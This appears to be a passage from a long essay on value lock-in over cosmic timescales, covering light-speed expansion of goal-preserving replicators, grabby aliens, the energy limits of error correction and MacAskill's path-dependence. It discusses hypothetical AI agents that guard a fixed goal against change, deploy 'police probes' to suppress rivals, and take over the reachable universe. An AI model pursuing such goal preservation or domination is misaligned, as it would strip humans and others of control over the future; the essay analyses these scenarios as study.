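The plan's strongest feature for a founder who wants to lock in a goal is that it leaves rivals very little time. A group that escapes at nearly the speed of light may be impossible to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could prevent such an escape by sending "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the galaxies. The probes could sit there unnoticed and stop anyone else from building probes. The dominance that an AI-run institution needs would then extend from one planet to a large part of the universe, provided the police probes' own goal did not change.

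### Growth at the speed of light

The 73 doublings cannot happen as fast as the machines can copy themselves. As with the backup copies, light speed confines them to an expanding sphere. After t years at light speed, its volume is

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

where c is the speed of light. If each region of space can support only so many machines, their number can grow at most as fast as t³. In a thin disc of stars like the Milky Way's, growth slows to roughly t² once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick.

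Cubic growth slows in percentage terms. A sphere must become 26% wider to double its volume, so a civilisation that has expanded at light speed for 1,000 years needs another 260 years to double its territory, and one that has expanded for a million years needs another 260,000. Bolt machines that can double every year spend nearly all of that time without new territory for their copies.

Speed matters a lot for the same reason. A wave that travels at 79% of its rival's speed fills only about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

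Slow growth also makes Shulman's plan harder for an impatient agent. Suppose a bolt machine discounts later bolts by 1% a year, and its eventual output depends on how much territory it holds. It does best to stop expanding after about 300 years, when its territory is growing by only 1% a year, and copiers would take everything beyond that. So the agent has to value bolts made in the distant future almost as much as bolts made now, just as an imperfect agent that keeps rewriting itself must.

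The speed of light also makes central correction almost useless. If engineers find a fault in the goal file ten years after launching a probe at 99% of light speed, their radio message will take another 990 years to reach it. At half the speed of light, the message would take only ten years. Once the probe has landed in a galaxy 100 million light years away, sending a question and getting an answer takes at least 200 million years, while a mutant whose numbers double every year could fill a solar system within decades. Each colony must therefore find and remove its own mutants.

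The town's stored judges would face the same delay. Each galaxy can have its own copies of the judges, but if the founding goal doesn't settle a case, copies in two galaxies may reach opposite rulings and not learn of the conflict for millions of years.

A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, suggested that we might want to decide on some things that should be true for all our descendants before they are too dispersed to coordinate. This is a good reason to think hard before launching the first probes, and it also means that the probes would carry any mistake in the goal with them.

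### When two frontiers meet

The founder cannot remove another kind of competitor, a civilisation that started elsewhere. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated when we might meet one. Their model describes "grabby" aliens, who expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until other grabby aliens displace them.

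The model tries to explain why humans seem to have appeared very early. If advanced life has to pass n very unlikely steps, such as the origin of complex cells, the chance of passing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as their middle estimate, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will last far more than ten times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, after which no new civilisation can arise in empty space.

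They estimate three numbers from evidence. They estimate n from the history of life on Earth, and the birth rate of grabby civilisations by treating today's date as a sample of when such civilisations begin. They infer a high expansion speed from the fact that we see no aliens, since we would probably see slow ones coming, whereas those travelling near the speed of light arrive soon after their light does.

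On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. An agent that could otherwise reach four billion galaxies would get less than 1% of them. If it meant to preserve its goal for a trillion years, it would have neighbours for at least 99.8% of that time.

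Much of this rests on one data point, the date when humanity appeared, and on the assumption that this date is typical. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes a tension between the idea that aliens fill most regions but not ours and the cosmological principle, which assumes that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. The objection doesn't seem fatal, because observers like us could exist only in regions that aliens had not yet filled.

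*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) instead questions the assumption that expanding civilisations are easy to see. Machines could spread without capturing the light of whole galaxies, so an empty sky would rule out only conspicuous civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise think colonists could hide fairly easily. If so, the estimate of the aliens' speed loses much of its support, and we might meet them with less warning. Hanson and colleagues also consider a version in which alien territory looks only slightly different. In that case, they predict lower speeds and borders that appear as long circular arcs in the sky.

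Tristan Cook replicated and extended the model in 2022. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) defends an even simpler model with three parameters, on the grounds that critics can dismiss an elaborate model by attacking any one of its assumptions. A model this simple is easier to check, but it leaves out factors that matter for lock-in, including mutation in the probes.

In the grabby model, two civilisations stop expanding where they meet. The bolt machines would then lose the chance to gain more territory but could keep making bolts in what they have. If the neighbours can take claimed stars, the border may not hold, and bolt machines facing defeat would have the reason Omohundro described to accept a changed goal. They cannot prepare by studying the neighbours, because a civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light gives very little warning.

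## How long the universe's energy can sustain a goal

Once the bolt machines can gain no more territory, they have to run on the energy they already hold. They use some of it every year, even if all they do is keep the goal file free of errors.

### The least energy a repair can use

Correcting errors discards information. Suppose a machine stores each bit three times, and one triple should read 111. If at most one bit has flipped since the last repair, the triple reads 111, 011, 101 or 110. After the repair it reads 111 in all four cases, so nobody can tell which of the four it was before.

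Discarding information gives off heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine that resets it to 0:

1. The cell has two possible states before the reset and one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q.
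4. The reset therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

This is the Landauer limit. At room temperature (300 K) it comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

The bolt machine keeps nine copies of its 10^12-bit description. Each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, so the machine corrects about nine million errors a year. The repairs discard the record of where the errors were, which by Shannon's formula is about 0.00002 bits for every stored bit, or 190 million bits a year. Discarding them at room temperature releases at least half a trillionth of a joule a year, whereas the machine uses a million joules every second when it is making bolts.

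### What reversible computation saves

A real repair system would use far more energy than this minimum, since it also has to read and compare nine trillion bits. In principle, though, a computer can avoid using nearly all of that extra energy if it never erases information.

An ordinary computer that adds 3 and 4 may overwrite both numbers with 7, which could equally have come from 2 and 5. If it keeps the 3 beside the 7, it can work back to the 4, so no information is lost and the step need not release any heat. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes how to do this for any computation. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies the answer, and then runs all its steps backwards, which returns its working memory to the initial state without erasing it. It still has to set up the input and write down the answer.

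Noise is harder to avoid. The computer can move a wrong bit into a spare memory cell instead of erasing it, but eventually it runs out of spare cells, and clearing a used one takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. The computer also needs blank memory for every new observation.

Speed has a cost too. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that driving a computation forward at a finite rate produces something like friction. The entropy produced per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so slower is better, but a slow step leaves more time for errors. If a step takes time τ, its cost is roughly

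a/τ + bτ

where a measures the friction and b the rate of errors. The cost is lowest at τ = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). A reversible computer can therefore make each step very cheap, but not free as long as errors keep happening.

### The Sun as a fuel supply

The Sun's mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^47 joules. That energy allows more bit erasures in colder surroundings. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 K and gets colder as space expands. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the temperature cannot fall below about 2.67 × 10^−30 K, because accelerating expansion itself produces faint radiation.

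| Temperature of the surroundings | Least energy per bit | Erasures from the Sun's mass-energy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10^−21 J | 6 × 10^67 |
| 3 K | 2.9 × 10^−23 J | 6 × 10^69 |
| 2.67 × 10^−30 K | 2.6 × 10^−53 J | 7 × 10^99 |

An agent that erases r bits a year can live on an energy supply E for

E / (r kT ln 2) years

Repairing all fifteen backups of the description each year discards about 2.9 billion bits. The Sun's mass-energy would be enough to keep discarding bits at that rate for 2 × 10^60 years at 3 K, and for 2 × 10^90 years at the lowest temperature.

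Thinking uses much more. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) noted in *Time without end* that a person gives off about 200 watts, which at body temperature is roughly 10^23 bits of entropy per second of awareness. He put the figure for all of humanity at 10^33 bits per second. A society operating at 3 K and producing entropy at humanity's rate could live on the Sun's mass-energy for about 2 × 10^29 years.

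These times assume the agent can turn all of the Sun's mass into usable energy. A star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life, so an agent limited to fusion would run out of energy about 1,500 times sooner.

An agent that erases information at any fixed yearly rate will eventually use up a finite energy supply. To last forever, it has to cut its yearly use fast enough that the total over all years is finite, which is the same condition the yearly risks had to meet.

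### Dyson's slower thoughts

Dyson looked for a way for a mind to have unlimited experience on a finite amount of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of, so it could move into ever colder hardware. He argued that at half the temperature, the same mind would think half as fast and use half as much energy per thought, so its power use would fall to a quarter.

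If the mind's temperature falls as 1/t^p, where t is the age of the universe, its number of thoughts per year also falls as 1/t^p, and the energy it uses per year falls as 1/t^(2p). Over all years, the total number of thoughts is infinite if p is at most 1, and the total energy is finite if p is more than 1/2. With p at 3/4, for example, the mind has infinitely many thoughts and uses a finite amount of energy.

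Waste heat makes this version of the plan fail. A mind's heat output falls as the square of its temperature, but Dyson showed that the maximum heat a radiator can give off falls as the cube. Below a certain temperature, the mind produces heat faster than it can lose it. For a society as complex as humanity, with a radiator containing as many electrons as all of Earth's living matter, that temperature is about 10^−21 K. The society cannot cool any further, so its power use stops falling and its energy runs out.

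Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society thinks for part of the time and sleeps for the rest, while its radiator works continuously. If it is awake for a share of the time proportional to its temperature, the thoughts per year fall as 1/t^(2p) and the energy per year as 1/t^(3p). Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 now gives infinite experience on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8. Starting today at 300 K, his schedule works out as follows:

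| Age of the universe, compared with today | Temperature | Share of time awake | Experience so far, in present ages of the universe | Share of all the energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 9.5 K | 3% | 36 | 68% |
| 10^8 | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 396 | 90% |
| 10^16 | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | 40,000 | 99% |

The whole infinite future of a society like ours would take about 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

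Memory was also a problem, because a fixed number of atoms can hold only a fixed number of digital bits. Dyson suggested using analog memory instead, such as the angle between two stars, which could store more and more decimal places as the universe expands.

Dyson's scheme, in which an agent thinks ever more slowly to stretch a finite supply of energy, would suit an agent whose goal is to keep thinking forever. It would not help one that wants to make as many bolts as possible, since each bolt takes the same amount of steel however slowly the agent works.

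### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that no material life can have infinitely many thoughts. They first argued that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, whatever the shape of the universe or the history of its expansion. Matter thins out as space grows, radiation thins out even faster, and any machine's gravity can pull in matter only from a limited region. This result does not refute Dyson, who had already planned for a finite supply, but it means that every civilisation eventually has to economise as he proposed.

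Their next objection is that Dyson's society has to keep getting colder, but in an accelerating universe its radiator would settle at the lowest temperature that space allows. The energy needed per thought would then stop falling, so a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. At 2.67 × 10^−30 K, the Sun's mass-energy is enough for a society like ours to have about 7 × 10^66 of Dyson's "moments of consciousness".

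Even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating, hibernating agents would need an alarm clock to wake them. The clock uses energy and produces waste heat, so it has its own minimum working temperature. Any clock with a finite number of parts will also eventually fail, and if it fails while all the agents are hibernating, none of them can repair it.

Damage that builds up during hibernation may be a more serious problem for lock-in than the clock. At the 1% yearly failure rate from earlier, a backup left alone for 1,000 years would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving until the bolt machines woke, so all fifteen backups would almost certainly be gone. Hibernation therefore requires far more durable copies, or caretakers that stay awake.

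Krauss and Starkman also doubted that the society could keep cooling down. In a universe that cools towards absolute zero, each object receives only a finite number of background photons over all future time, so it eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. An object's energy also comes in steps of fixed size, and when the typical thermal energy falls well below the smallest step, the object almost stops radiating.

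Reversible computing can use almost no energy, but a civilisation with finite memory has to erase old records to make room for new ones, and erasing produces heat. Each time the system gives off heat, it drops to a lower energy state. Krauss and Starkman argue that a finite system has only finitely many such states, so it can carry out only finitely many computations that involve erasing data. It could shuffle the same data forever, but they do not count that as life.

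According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his core argument holds if the minds are analog rather than digital computers. The reply is plausible for energy steps, because a system that grows as the universe expands can have smaller and smaller steps. Krauss and Starkman mention this possibility but say only that it has its own challenges.

Analog minds would store a fixed goal poorly because error correction needs discrete values. The agent could keep its goal in a digital file and think in analog, but the file would still need repairs, and each repair erases bits. The agent could maintain the file forever only if errors became rare fast enough for their total number to be finite.

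### What acceleration rules out

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He assumed that temperatures could fall towards zero without limit and that more and more galaxies would come into view. Both assumptions are false if the acceleration is permanent. *The Beginning and the End* adds that Dyson's scheme fails in that case, so the analog reply does not make it work.

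Acceleration also removes the objection that the society would eventually be unable to get rid of heat. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the faint radiation of an accelerating universe never fades away, so nothing loses thermal contact with it. The society could always release heat, but the energy needed to erase each bit would no longer fall.

Nobody knows whether the acceleration will last, because nobody knows what causes it. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy, and the standard model of cosmology treats its density as constant. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) notes that a changing density would alter the future expansion. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) surveys the competing models and concludes that life would eventually end in most of them. Uncertainty about dark energy is therefore a reason to doubt any specific date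 predicted for the far future, but only a weak reason to expect that a goal could last forever.

### Whether to wait for the cold

If erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, an agent with a finite supply might do better to save it. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule will allow about 10^30 times as many erasures at the lowest temperature as it does today. On that basis, the Earth's mass-energy could eventually power more computation than that of the whole observable universe could now. They suggest that early alien civilisations may have taken control of large regions and then aestivated, or gone dormant as some animals do in hot summers, which would explain why we see no sign of them.

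The background reaches its lowest temperature in about 1.4 trillion years by their estimate. An agent cannot then use its energy quickly, because its own waste heat would warm it up again. Their examples for a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies, which uses all its ordinary matter as fuel, show how much patience matters:

| Working temperature | Power | Time until the fuel runs out | Erasures |
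|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^−6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | 10^90 |
| 10^−8 K | 10^10 W | 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| About 10^−30 K | About 10^−75 W | About 10^130 years | 10^115 |

(The paper gives 10^80 erasures in the first case. That seems to be a slip, since dividing the energy by the Landauer limit gives about 10^90.)

The same fuel would allow about 6 × 10^84 erasures at today's 3 K. If matter decays after about 10^33 years, the civilisation has to follow the first plan, and waiting multiplies the number of erasures by about 400,000 instead of 10^30. In the last plan, it has to wait about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape.

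Bennett and colleagues reply that waiting gains nothing at present. The Landauer limit depends on the background temperature only if the agent dumps its heat into the background, and it could put the heat somewhere else. Erasing bits uses up negentropy, which is the gap between a system's actual entropy and its maximum possible entropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature and date.

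In one example, an agent has a hot store and a cold store. It runs an engine on the heat that flows between them, uses the engine to erase bits, and puts the resulting entropy into the cold store. This continues until both stores reach the same temperature. The number of bits the agent can erase depends only on the initial state of the two stores, so it loses nothing by erasing them now. The present universe is full of similar temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and the cold planets and gas near them.

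Waiting pays only once an agent has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. After that, its only source of work is the difference between its warm matter at temperature R and the colder background at T. If C is the heat capacity of the matter, this difference is enough to erase

(C / (k ln 2)) × (R/T − 1 − ln(R/T)) bits

Suppose a body with heat capacity C and its background both start at 3 K, and the background temperature then halves ten times. An agent that waits until the end to use the temperature difference can erase about 1,016 × C/(k ln 2) bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant. An agent that uses up the difference after every halving can erase about 3 × C/(k ln 2) bits.

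Even at that stage, Bennett and colleagues think an agent could do better than wait. It could build large empty boxes, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use them as extra cold stores. It therefore has a reason to keep acquiring matter, even matter with no useful energy.

Bennett and colleagues' argument about the thermodynamics seems right, though they concede that a more realistic model might undermine both sides' conclusions, since both simply model the background as an endless heat reservoir at one temperature. The dispute affects what a long-lived agent would do now. Sandberg and colleagues think it can let the stars burn, since starlight carries off so little of their mass. But the loss is larger when measured as negentropy, because an agent needs the temperature difference between a hot star and a cold sky to erase bits. An agent trying to pursue its goal for as long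 as possible would probably want to collect the light or put the stars out, and either would require it to expand early.

### A timetable for the far future

All these plans have to fit around events that no agent is likely to prevent.

| Time from now | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 billion years | The brightening Sun ends complex life on Earth |
| 7–8 billion years | The Sun swallows the Earth |
| Tens of billions of years | Star formation dies away |
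| About 150 billion years | Groups of galaxies lose contact with each other |
| About 10^14 years | The last ordinary stars have burned out and cooled |
| About 10^19 years | Galaxies have lost most of their stars |
| 10^34 years or later | Protons decay, if they decay at all |
| 10^64 years | A black hole with the mass of the Sun evaporates |
| 10^65 years | Solid matter flows like a liquid |
| Up to 10^100 years | The largest black holes evaporate |

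The first two dates come from Forethought, and most of the later ones come from Dyson and from Sandberg and colleagues. The dates for the Sun are the most certain, although the lowest estimates for the end of life on Earth are hundreds of millions of years from now. Sandberg and colleagues give two dates for galaxies losing their stars, 10^16 years in one place and 10^19 in another.

The expansion of space causes this loss of contact. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds our galaxy together with 54 others in the Local Group, and everything outside the group is moving away. A traveller who left today at the speed of light could reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This reachable universe contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can see, and it is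 shrinking. After about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves the Local Group will ever reach another group. Ord notes that other estimates are 100 and 175 billion years, and that all these limits would need recalculating if the standard model of cosmology were wrong.

Isolation would greatly help an agent protect its goal. Forethought points out that if a single institution controls a whole group of galaxies when the isolation begins, no outsider can ever disturb it again. Aliens would be a danger for the first 150 billion years, but after that they would be out of reach unless they held part of the same group.

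Once the agent is isolated, it also cannot add to its supplies. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could increase them beforehand by sending out probes to ship matter home. Most of the matter would be used as fuel for the trip, and about 8% of what the probes could reach would arrive. That would still be around 2,700 times the mass of the supercluster the agent started with. If the probes cannot use dark matter or thin gas as fuel, the gain would be at least a hundred times smaller.

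Proton decay is the most important unknown in the table. Every atom contains protons, so if they decay, all ordinary matter slowly disappears. Dyson assumed they were stable, and no experiment has detected a decay. The lower limits on their lifetime range from 10^29 years, which Bennett and colleagues cite, to the 10^34 years that Sandberg and colleagues use. With a lifetime of 10^34 years, a 1,000-tonne bolt machine would lose one proton or neutron about every 17 years. The loss would be negligible for a very long time, but after 10^34 years nearly two-thirds of the machine would be gone, along with the same share of every backup. The agent could not make replacements, because the spare material would have decayed too.

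### A danger without a date

Vacuum decay is not in the timetable because it could happen at any time or never. This common-cause failure would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could detect it before it arrived or move a copy out of its way.

The expansion of space would eventually give some protection from vacuum decay, because a decay that started near one isolated group of galaxies could never reach the others. But the agent also couldn't use a copy in one group to replace a copy lost in another. Suppose that vacuum decay has a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of destroying any given group, independently of the rest. A copy in one group would then last a trillion years on average. If the agent had copies in a billion isolated groups, the last survivor would last only about 21 trillion years on average, whereas a few dozen independent copies could last practically forever if lost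 ones could be replaced.

An agent could conceivably cause such a disaster itself if it tried to change the dark energy in its neighbourhood, either to slow the universe's expansion or to remove the lower limit on its temperature. Sandberg and colleagues think this is unlikely to be possible, and warn that even a small local change could be as destructive as vacuum decay.

### Keeping a goal and acting on it

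A stored goal may need hardly any energy, even for repairs. In cold storage, heat almost never flips a bit. Quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross barriers they lack the energy to climb, continues at any temperature, but it is extremely rare for large, heavy bits. An agent that carved its goal into metal blocks and left them somewhere cold and dark could go a very long time without repairing them. After 10^65 years, however, even metal flows into a ball under its own gravity, which would erase the writing.

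Acting on the goal takes far more energy than preserving it. A bolt machine at full power uses about 10^26 times the minimum energy it needs to keep its file correct. The Sun's mass-energy could run one machine for 6 × 10^33 years. It could run 1.2 billion machines, the number Earth's heat balance allows, for about 5 × 10^24 years. Matter burned as fuel cannot become bolts, so an agent with this goal has to choose between making bolts and running for longer.

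A sleeping agent's goal also has no influence on anything outside its vault. While the agent sleeps, a rival could evolve on a planet in the same group of galaxies, or a faulty bolt machine could start to multiply. The agent could keep a few guards awake to deal with such threats. The mass-energy of one star like the Sun could run fifteen bolt machines at full power for about 4 × 10^32 years, and thirty such stars could run them for more than 10^34 years. A galaxy contains billions of stars, so if protons do decay after about that long, the guards would run out of solid matter long before they ran out of energy.

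## How one lasting goal closes off other futures

An agent can keep its goal for a trillion years without limiting what anyone else can do, like the bolt machine on an asteroid that nobody else will ever visit. How far an agent narrows the future depends on what it takes away from others and whether they could get it back if the agent failed. It can narrow the future by using up free energy, occupying places that others could have used, or preventing rivals from arising.

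### What comes back if the agent fails

Free energy that the bolt machines have used cannot be recovered. The Sun's mass-energy could run 1.2 billion machines for about 5 × 10^24 years, so if they failed after a fifth of that time, their successors would have four-fifths of the fuel left. The bolts are a smaller loss, because anyone with energy to spare can melt them down. They cannot serve as fusion fuel, though, because iron nuclei are already among the most tightly bound.

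When an occupier fails, the place it held becomes free again, but without the resources it used up. Stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light, so the longer an occupation lasts, the less energy remains for others. Groups of galaxies lose contact with each other after about 150 billion years, so if a place becomes free after that, only somebody already in the same group can reach it.

Preventing rivals takes hardly any resources, but the civilisations that would have arisen are gone. Others may arise instead. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers what would happen if humans died out and most other mammals did not. He thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.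 Taking both chances as 50%, the chance that nobody fills the gap is

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

The longer an agent that suppresses rivals lasts, the lower the chance of a different future. If it fails after a million years, evolution on Earth has almost as much time left as before. If it fails after a billion, Earth may be too hot for life, and then only aliens could bring about a different future.

### An eater and a warden

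Two hypothetical agents, an eater and a warden, both spread at nearly the speed of light. The eater turns everything it reaches into waste heat. The warden posts a few guards at each star and stops anyone else from building probes or weapons, but otherwise leaves things alone.

| Time until the agent fails | What the eater leaves | What the warden leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | Nothing in our galaxy, almost everything beyond it | Nearly everything, including a habitable Earth |
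| 1 billion years | Nothing within about a billion light years, but over 99.9% of the region it could have reached | Nearly everything, though Earth may be too hot for life |
| 100 trillion years | Nothing it could ever have reached | Over 99% of the mass, but no ordinary stars still shining |

The eater's damage grows roughly as the cube of its lifetime, so the rare cases where it lasts very long matter most. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each year, it lasts a billion years on average, but the average volume it destroys is six times what it would destroy in exactly a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space.

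After 100 trillion years, the warden will have left plenty of matter, but there may be nobody to use it, because new life would have to arise without starlight. A warden that lets people live on their own planets therefore leaves far more futures open than one that sterilises those planets, even if both use the same amount of energy.

Agents like the eater are a central worry in *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He calls them "locust-like" because they value consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. The copiers in the race for the stars behave much the same way. When bolt machines race nail machines, both would prefer to waste less, which gives them a reason to make a deal. Locusts lack that reason because fast consumption is what they value.

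### Persistent path-dependence

Whether an eater, a warden or neither gets control could depend on something small that happens early. MacAskill's essay for Forethought is about early events of this kind. He was answering the objection that the effects of our actions will wash out over long periods, with human extinction as the only exception. An effect shows "persistent path-dependence", in his terms, if it meets three conditions:

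1. It could easily not have happened if history had gone differently.
2. We should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts, assuming that is long.
3. Knowing about it should change our estimate of how good even the very distant future will be.

Suppose a landslide on launch day delays the bolt machines, and nail machines take most of the stars. The landslide happened by chance, and its effect could last as long as the nail machines do. But if a galaxy of nails is exactly as worthless as a galaxy of bolts, the landslide does not meet the third condition.

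MacAskill prefers the idea of predictable path-dependence to lock-in, partly because of cases like rulers who could reform their society but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't solve the problem, because too strict a definition of persistence leaves out a society stuck forever in a cycle of booms and busts, while too loose a definition includes cases that are not lock-in. An early event can also set a direction without fixing any state. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after someone builds superintelligent AI. The winner's form of government might later change beyond recognition, yet who won could still affect how good the far future is. He thinks lock-in, as defined in the earlier Forethought report, is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

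He describes seven mechanisms that could produce such effects. Four give people more control over the future, including AI-run institutions, immortality and the ability to edit one's own mind. Rival countries could use AI-run institutions to enforce a treaty if each could verify the goals of the other's military AI. Immortality could keep a ruler in power, and if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. People may also learn to edit their own minds, and a zealot could then make his faith immune to evidence and add a wish never to undo the change.

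The fourth, the design of new beings, seems to require the least force. If a dictator chooses the preferences of most new minds, he can create a population that sincerely supports him and that he doesn't need to spy on. Even without a dictator, people could give every new mind the moral views of the day. This would remove one source of moral progress, the ability of new generations to disagree with old ones.

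The other three mechanisms remove things that used to upset rulers' plans. Two of them, the end of invention and the concentration of power, would also protect the AI-run institution described earlier. MacAskill expects concentrated power to be particularly bad under a dictator, because the people who seize such power are more likely to be sadists or psychopaths, and nobody can make them defend their views. Finally, if defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, its first owners could keep it indefinitely. The rule for allocating stars would then matter greatly, since "finders keepers" favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins and an auction favours whoever is richest.

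Rulers, like the founders of an AI-run institution, can build up their hold on power in stages, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the first stage lasts ten years and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, 27 stages last more than a billion years. But a government with a 5% chance of failing at each stage has only a 25% chance of getting through all 27, so the risk per stage has to keep falling, like the yearly risk to the backup copies.

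### How sure MacAskill is, and who disagrees

MacAskill is not confident that these things will happen. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, its variance falls by a third when the odds shift from 50:50 to about 79:21. The estimate is an average, though, so it would also fit a one-in-three chance that the variance falls to zero this century and a two-in-three chance that it doesn't fall at all.

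This is urgent partly because he thinks it could begin soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he gives more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, starts within ten years.

A reader of the summary objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until only some survived, through natural selection. In that case, the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. MacAskill's mechanisms suggest this might not happen, because one power may dominate or defenders may have the advantage. Whether defenders would have the advantage depends on how war in space would work, which nobody knows, though a commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance at perhaps 80%.

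Other critics doubt that people can steer the outcome. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a blog post on MacAskill's 2022 book, disputes his claims that society is relatively plastic now, that we can shape its future values, and that history tends to start plastic and become rigid. *On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in the journal *Bioethics*, accepts that values could lock in but doubts that concern for the far future would be one of them, because people favour themselves and those close to them.

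In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader doubted that anyone's actions could matter for millions of years. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote part of the same Forethought series, replied that he was not confident of it either, but found it plausible enough to affect what we prioritise. That seems fair, but the case for acting then depends on being able to predict which actions help.

### Putting a number on closure

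Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which also gives the limits on error-correcting codes, can show how much an event narrows the future. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ...)

Suppose ten value systems are equally likely to end up in control. The entropy H is then log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the probability of one rises to 99% and the other nine share the remaining 1% equally, H falls to about 0.11 bits, with 0.014 from the likely winner and 0.098 from the others. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among about 1.08 equally likely options.

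This number is the same whichever value system wins. Say that one of the ten would make the future worth 100 and the other nine would make it worth nothing:

| Situation | Uncertainty in bits | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equally likely | 3.3 | 10 | 900 |
| The good one at 99% | 0.11 | 99 | 99 |
| A worthless one at 99% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 11 |

Variance, which MacAskill uses, at least accounts for how much the outcomes differ in value. But it falls steeply whether the future turns out well or badly, so it has to be reported with the expected value. People will also disagree about what value to assign each outcome. Moorhouse contrasts those who think a great future must carry on recognisably human values with those who think it must be radically different from humanity today.

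Like the definition of lock-in by prediction, both measures leave out how the winner came to power. A general who seizes power over a weekend and a society that debates for ten thousand years could both leave 0.11 bits. The society is probably more likely to find the good option, but only the expected value would reflect this.

The number of bits also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose we split the bolt goal into 1,024 equally likely thread sizes, which adds 10 bits whenever bolts win. At the start, bolts have a 10% chance of winning, so the total is 3.3 + 1 = 4.3 bits. Once their chance rises to 99%, the total is 0.11 + 9.9, or about 10 bits. This count suggests that more futures are open than before, even though the universe will almost certainly be filled with bolts.

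The number can also be low when there is a lot of variety. If ten groups sign an unbreakable treaty that gives each a tenth of the stars, no uncertainty remains about who controls what, yet all ten value systems survive.

### If every path led to the same place

An early event doesn't close off other futures if the outcome would have been the same without it. Forethought's report on lock-in describes three views that would make this true: humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years, competition will turn all intelligent life into efficient reproducers, or moral reflection will lead everyone to the same higher goal. The report argues that the outcome does depend on early events, but grants that someone could reasonably argue that any of the three is probable.

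Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways for values to stop changing. One power can take over and forbid change, or competition can make the fittest values the most common. Under competition, it would hardly matter whose values had an early lead. Such a world might not be completely bleak. Carlsmith points out that even locust-like agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they may be conscious, and their ways of competing might stay as varied as an ecosystem. He still thinks we should not simply let such a world happen, because it could plausibly be really bad.

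A more hopeful idea is that reflection leads people to converge on what is good. If that is right, even a world dictator might work out what is good and then do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers several reasons to expect such convergence and finds them all fairly weak.

People already agree about a lot, including the value of health and wealth. But health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement may disappear once people have plenty of both and start pursuing what they want for its own sake. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

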